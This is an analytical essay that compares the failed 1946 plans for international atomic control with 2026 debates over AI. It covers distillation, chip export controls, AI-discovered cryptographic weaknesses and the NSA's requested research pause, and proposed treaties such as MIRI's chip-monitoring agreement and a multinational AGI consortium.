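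Distillation is hard to stop because the developer sells the answers that a rival needs to copy the model. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the copying less useful, but a company that mistook an honest customer for a distiller would be selling that customer a worse product without saying so. The only way to avoid the problem completely is not to release the model.

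### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Fourteen months later, a source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can get models about as capable as those the leading companies were selling roughly three months earlier.

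A lag of three months measures only part of the lead, so it is not a decisive argument against relying on secrecy. The lag is measured between released models, and the American companies have stronger ones they have not released. A model can also match another on public tests but do worse at unfamiliar work, especially if its developers distilled answers to similar questions.

The lag also does not measure how many copies each side can run. Many forecasts of the 1940s similarly failed to distinguish clearly between a first bomb and a useful stockpile. A company that has matched a frontier model but has few chips is a little like the Soviet Union in September 1949, which had shown that it could build a bomb but could not yet use bombs on anything like the American scale.

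### What chip controls can delay

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Of everything a rival needs, chips are most like the plants and ore of 1945, and they are probably easier to control than uranium was. Groves tried to buy up the known uranium deposits, but Soviet geologists found others. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Another company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the best AI chips. China is building its own industry, but it has to reproduce one of the most difficult manufacturing processes in the world.

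Chip controls slow a rival's training runs and experiments and limit how many copies of a model it can run, including a stolen one, but they do little against a thief who needs only one server.

Until recently the chip controls also had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. Nobody could have used the plants at Oak Ridge remotely to enrich uranium. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are, and the resellers in the distillation advisory show how easily a customer can hide its identity by buying through someone else.

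*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips. Moonshot had some reason to exaggerate the damage from a rule it opposed. But the estimate fits what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024. He said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said that keeping a model closed could give its owner only a temporary advantage.

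Both remarks are plausible, and together they describe the situation fairly well. Ideas and methods spread within months, and distillation lets others copy some of a model's ability even when its weights are secure. Computing power spreads more slowly. A company or government that protects its weights and restricts chips can probably keep a lead for some time, but that lead will come increasingly from how much AI it can run and less from knowing something others don't. Truman was describing the American lead in much the same way by the end of his news conference of 8 October 1945.

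A short delay is useful only if people use it. In 1945, a few more years would not have produced a defence against the atomic bomb. Some dangers from AI are different, because people can use a delay to repair software, replace weak systems and warn those who depend on them.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the second half of 2026, American companies and officials had to decide what to do with AI discoveries in cryptography that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and lets computers verify who sent them.

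At first the companies published openly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks that AI had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication did little harm and helped other cryptographers.

Later, more serious findings concerned encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, asked them to pause. Geo News reported, citing two unnamed sources, that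 all three did. Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google had almost stopped in November.

VandeHei writes that the secret "held for months", which is some evidence that a few companies and an intelligence agency can keep one for that long. It came out in stages. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

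The agencies could hardly tell people to hurry without telling rivals where to look. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also disclosed that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, that unreleased AI models had been involved, and that the American post-quantum standards did not have them. A foreign laboratory could infer that it was worth searching for such weaknesses and that it should start with the older systems. Franck's committee had thought it worth hiding the equivalent fact about the bomb for years. The warning was probably justified, because the owners of vulnerable systems could act on it.

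The two companies had found their weaknesses separately, much as British and Soviet physicists independently worked out how little fissile material a bomb would need. This is the best evidence in the affair that others will find the weaknesses too. It does not show that they will do so quickly, because both companies had unreleased models and far more computing power than most rivals.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2012, had argued the day before the joint statement that mathematical discoveries could not be assumed to stay within national borders "or a handful of AI laboratories" (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepted careful disclosure, including time for people to repair their systems, but opposed slowing the research because that would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She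 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their own support, so the two sides disagree less than they might seem to. Both favour withholding dangerous details for a time. They disagree about the pause, which the companies did not mention in their statement. If the Reuters sources are right, the companies had already slowed their own research at the government's request when they quoted a warning against slowing research.

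The best argument for the pause is that a discovery creates something to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A mathematical method is easier to steal than a model's weights, and a thief might not need a frontier model to use it. But a pause also leaves defenders knowing less about which systems are weak. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, compared with an estimated Chinese lag of about three. That comparison is rough, since the lag refers to models in general and nobody outside China knows how far its laboratories have got with cryptography. Still, a pause cannot safely last long if only American companies observe it.

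How long the secret has to last depends on how fast people replace the old cryptographic methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and a 2024 draft plan from NIST, the American standards agency, allowed until 2035 to retire the older methods completely. Even a prompt change will not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decrypt later. A year of secrecy would be very valuable, but almost only to companies that used it to replace their systems.

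Anthropic's separate findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods, were harder to keep quiet. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that the company shared them privately with several cryptographers in November. By 26 November *Nature* was speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and a new website for a group of cryptographers who had promised a statement added to the rumours. When Anthropic published the findings on 30 November, the group concluded that they did not break any deployed standard in practice. Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. The censors of 1946 had faced the same problem with the Pennsylvania physicists, because any visible reaction could confirm what the censors wanted to hide.

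Geo News reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency might see significant findings first, and commercial users might lose the ability to search for weaknesses with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot.

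Soghoian is right to doubt that a monopoly could be permanent, and the American government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. But the NSA may need secrecy only until the most important systems have changed over. Clearances are a poor way to protect that secrecy, because the companies employ many foreign researchers. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The "restricted data" rules of 1946 created the same difficulty.

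## Proposals to control AI internationally

If rivals can match the best AI models within months, a country gains little by being the only one to stop developing them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Like the atomic scientists, the four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, conclude that only an international agreement would be enough.

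While the atomic scientists feared the bomb in an enemy's hands, Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, whoever builds it. They think nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers want. If they are right, a government that broke an agreement and built superintelligence first would endanger itself, so it would have much less reason to cheat than Stalin had. But this would deter governments only if they believed it. Nobody in 1946 doubted what an atomic bomb would do, whereas experts disagree widely about superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

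### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations for guidance on technologies such as AI, and drew nine lessons:

1. Proposals that would normally seem naive or extreme can become official policy.
2. People on the same side of the argument often have different reasons for being there.
3. Realists, who think first of national power, may support international control, which may need them to become policy.
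4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
5. The public will probably have a powerful influence on it.
6. Technical experts can do a great deal to shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Governments muddle through with short-term aims and poor information.
8. It is difficult to agree on a workable scheme.
9. Trying to cooperate can itself cost a country strategic, diplomatic, political or technological advantages.

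The first lesson is a fair answer to the claim that an AI treaty is politically impossible, since the only government with atomic bombs formally offered to give them up. It gives weaker support to any particular treaty, because the offer failed. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that 1946 is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise learning more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome.

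They give a list of ways in which AI is a poor match for the bomb:

| | Atomic technology in the 1940s | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies, likely to press on whatever governments do |
| Secrecy | Heavy, except for the basic science | Knowledge is public, international and widely held |
| Civilian use | Unclear value, few sites | Already a major economic technology, and easier to enter |
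| Recognising the danger | Fairly easy | Harder, because the risks are subtle, theoretical or fantastic-sounding |
| Preventing accidents | Probably easier | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Other countries can see tests and missiles, and controlling the supply chain disrupts little industry | Harder in both respects |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can reliably retaliate | No obvious limit |

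The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war and had visibly destroyed two cities, whereas AI might not cause comparable destruction before governments have to decide whether to control it. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

The entry on secrecy is the most outdated, since the leading companies now conceal much of how they train their models. The entry on private developers is accurate but probably matters less than it seems, because Congress put atomic energy under government control in 1946 and could regulate AI companies by law. The harder problem is that millions of people and businesses already use these companies' products, whereas in 1946 nobody had an atomic power station to give up.

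The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that AI's strategic value has no limit. After 1949 a country with enough bombs to retaliate could tolerate a rival with more of them. If each advance in AI brings a further advantage, a country that is behind cannot tolerate its rival's lead in the same way, and one that is ahead has more to lose by stopping.

### A treaty that counts chips

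Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement to control advanced AI chips, much as the 1946 plans would have controlled uranium. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The United States and China would lead a coalition that controls the chips, limits training and restricts some research until people have learned how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

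Intelligence agencies and police would first look for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. Inspectors at the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

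The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer must report its code and data and get approval, and inspectors may pause the run.
- **Above 10²⁴:** no training, with possible exceptions for narrow purposes such as medicine.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model. The agreement would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵.

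The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, as a rough calculation shows. If an H100 manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, sixteen of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone cheating with a hundred such clusters in different buildings could do it in about a week, but only if the clusters worked together efficiently over long distances. The draft therefore restricts research on such distributed training.

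Under the draft, an international technical body would supervise the chips but not own them, whereas countries would have handed ownership of their uranium mines to the Atomic Development Authority. But the draft borrows from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in making any large cluster outside a monitored facility a violation, whatever its owner uses it for.

Inspectors inside the facilities would have to tell lawful work from unlawful work in the same plant, a problem the Acheson–Lilienthal board had tried to avoid. Running a model and training one used to look fairly different. But in reinforcement learning, a newer method, much of the training consists of the model producing answers that the developer's software scores, so much of the work resembles ordinary use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such recent changes could weaken their proposed agreement if governments wait.

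### Models that already exist

The draft would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this because they wanted to preserve the benefits of current AI and because policing how people use finished models would require much more intrusive inspection. They warn that governments must stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controls on training would come too late after that.

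That condition was easier to meet when the draft appeared in November 2025 than it is now. A year later, unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in cryptographic systems still in use. Governments signing the agreement today would have to decide whether such models count as safe existing technology, and if not, how to check that their owners had stopped running them.

The draft could do little to control open-weight models. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights, and the draft would not require a cluster that small to be in a monitored facility. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan could have collected the world's few atomic bombs and small stocks of plutonium, but nobody can collect every copy of a model's weights. A treaty that starts by controlling chips can therefore mainly affect which models people train next.

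### Software that needs fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can train, inspectors would have to lower the limit on cluster size at the same rate:

N(t) = 16 / 3ᵗ

Here N is the largest cluster, in H100s, that anyone could keep without monitoring, and t is the number of years since the agreement began. The limit would fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, which MIRI puts in the range of an ordinary home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself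 cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

This problem was much smaller for uranium. Better bomb designs needed less plutonium, but engineers could not cut the amount threefold every year, and physics set a minimum. Controlling chips alone would therefore gain a few years at most, and Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement must also restrict research.

The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and anything that would undermine inspection. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview these people, and whistleblowers would have confidential ways to report violations. Scher and colleagues cite the "restricted data" rules of 1946 among the precedents.

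This is the least convincing part of the draft. Groves had told the Senate that inspectors would have to go into private homes because the theory of the bomb began on blackboards. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, inspectors could mostly ignore theory, since nobody could turn it into a bomb without uranium. MIRI's plan has to cover theory, because better theory reduces the number of chips a violator needs. Scher and colleagues also say that AI systems may eventually do AI research themselves, though they call the timing unclear. A government might then need to hide only a modest number of chips and very few people.

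The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Governments would agree to pause only when their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would be easier to sign because nobody would have to stop anything immediately. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Governments could also have a dispute like the one over Baruch's stages, each suspecting that the others would judge the danger according to who was ahead.

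### Who could veto an inspection

MIRI's proposed agreement would have an Executive Council that decides unanimously, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. The council would approve inspections at short notice, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Evatt raised this objection in 1946, when he warned that permanent members could use the veto to exempt themselves.

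The draft has two ways around the veto. Both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies, and a signatory with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could act without the council's permission. It could impose sanctions or, in an emergency, carry out a limited cyberattack or military strike, which the council would review. This is close to Acheson's view of the Baruch Plan, that no treaty can create an authority able to police a great power. The draft makes enforcement explicit, but it requires two nuclear-armed countries to accept in writing that one might bomb the other's data centres. A government might reasonably fear that its rival would treat weak evidence as credible when it wanted to strike.

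The agreement could also collapse quickly. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had counted on a year or more of warning if a country seized an atomic plant. Under MIRI's agreement, the data centres would stay in working order in the countries that owned them, and a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Scher and colleagues admit that the warning might be short. Dismantling the chips and the factories might extend it to a decade or more, but they rejected that option because people would lose the use of existing models. Members leaving lawfully would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

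Inspectors would probably see less of military value in data centres than they would have seen while travelling around Stalin's Soviet Union, and the draft would let them examine a developer's data only under supervision, on the developer's premises. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security at declared facilities. To find hidden chips, however, inspectors would still have to enter places that a government had reasons to keep closed, so the trade-off would remain there.

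### One international developer

A closer equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority would build advanced AI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work.) Member countries would support the consortium, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could still make narrow AI systems, much as universities could have run small reactors under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

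Computing power would again take the place of uranium, but the consortium would own the largest concentrations of it used for general-purpose training. Inspectors would therefore not have to decide whether a company's large training run was lawful, a problem that MIRI's draft leaves open. The consortium would also give good researchers something to do, which the Acheson–Lilienthal board thought essential.

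A moratorium alone would leave existing weights with the companies that hold them. If those companies kept their best models, the consortium might start behind the firms it was supposed to replace. If they had to contribute them, American companies would be giving up most of what the consortium needed, and the US government would want to know what it got in return and when. The 1946 dispute over stages was about the same question. Truman could have offered Oak Ridge without buying it from anyone, but today's models belong to companies with investors and paying customers.

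The seizure of a facility would be more dangerous than under the 1946 plan. A country that seized an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs, but one that seized the consortium's data centre might get a finished model. A member's spy could also copy the weights without seizing anything. The consortium would need to keep its models from the governments that staffed it. Los Alamos had failed to keep its bomb designs even from the Soviet Union, which had no part in staffing the laboratory.

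Scher and colleagues mention a joint project as an alternative to their plan but reject it for now because, they argue, an international laboratory would know no better than a private one how to make superintelligence safe. However, they list a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions that might justify lifting the halt.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* describes an alliance of non-governmental groups that wants a global federal organisation to manage the risks and benefits of AI. Countries are to join the coalition later. The coalition takes the Baruch Plan of 1946 as its model, so the new organisation would presumably control AI research, models, data centres and chips.

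The Coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, is more concerned with how countries would write such a treaty. *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, on his website, attributes the failure of 1946 to the need to satisfy all five countries with a Security Council veto. Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, proposed an "open intergovernmental constituent assembly" instead, in which participating countries would draft the organisation's charter together.

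The Baruch plan failed because it needed the Soviet Union's cooperation. No veto stopped the UN Atomic Energy Commission from adopting its principles. An assembly could likewise outvote the United States or China on AI, but it could not inspect their data centres without their consent. Changing the voting procedure might help smaller countries agree among themselves, but it would not give a leading power a reason to join.

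The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI later seems to have recognised this. In a funding appeal, it calls Donald Trump "the bottleneck" and says it is trying to persuade about a dozen people who could change his mind. Guerreschi names JD Vance, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon among them, and offers a 356-page memo arguing that a well-designed treaty could prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism. The Coalition had raised $70,000 by then. Approaching the few people who can decide is a sensible lesson to draw from 1946, but Bohr had already tried it in 1944, when he met both Churchill and Roosevelt and persuaded neither.

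As with MIRI's agreement, open-weight models would remain on private computers whatever the charter said.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

In 1946 the United States, which had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, proposed international control, and the Soviet Union refused. But at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Chinese leaders have been calling for global AI governance since 2023.

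Trump repeated the point on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), drawing on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He also said people had to be "very careful" in managing its bad elements. The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı reported the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would match his words in September. If that version is right, he was rejecting international rules but not necessarily strict American ones. In either version, he opposed anything like the proposals above.

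Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, called at the same meeting for AI to remain under human control. IANS reports that he also wanted industries to adopt AI more widely, so he was not asking anyone to stop building it.

Both governments have reasons to avoid a halt. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Groves made the same kind of argument about ore. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would think a halt made its second place permanent, particularly under MIRI's terms, which would leave the Americans with more chips and put China's new chip factories under foreign monitoring.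 If it expected to fall further behind, it would have more reason to accept a halt, but the Americans would have less reason to offer one.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China nevertheless agreed in May to begin new talks on AI safety. Former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give the US government insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion and so say as little as possible. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first discussion took place in September, as part of trade negotiations.

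After a summit in Washington that month, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

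The Shenzhen meeting produced one more specific commitment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this pledge, because it cannot see how the other's commanders reach a decision. Gromyko's ban on atomic bombs had the same weakness. The pledge may still be useful, because both countries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

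MIRI's staged plan starts with modest steps like these. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of information about chips or training runs, which would have to come before any verifiable limits. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his administration tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, Business Standard, 2026). Similarly, Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945 while Groves was trying to buy up the world's uranium.

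António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms. In September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models.

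These aims are compatible with shared testing and incident reports, but much harder to combine with a treaty that lets the United States and China decide who may train a large model. Under such a treaty, many of these countries would give up something they had only just begun to acquire.
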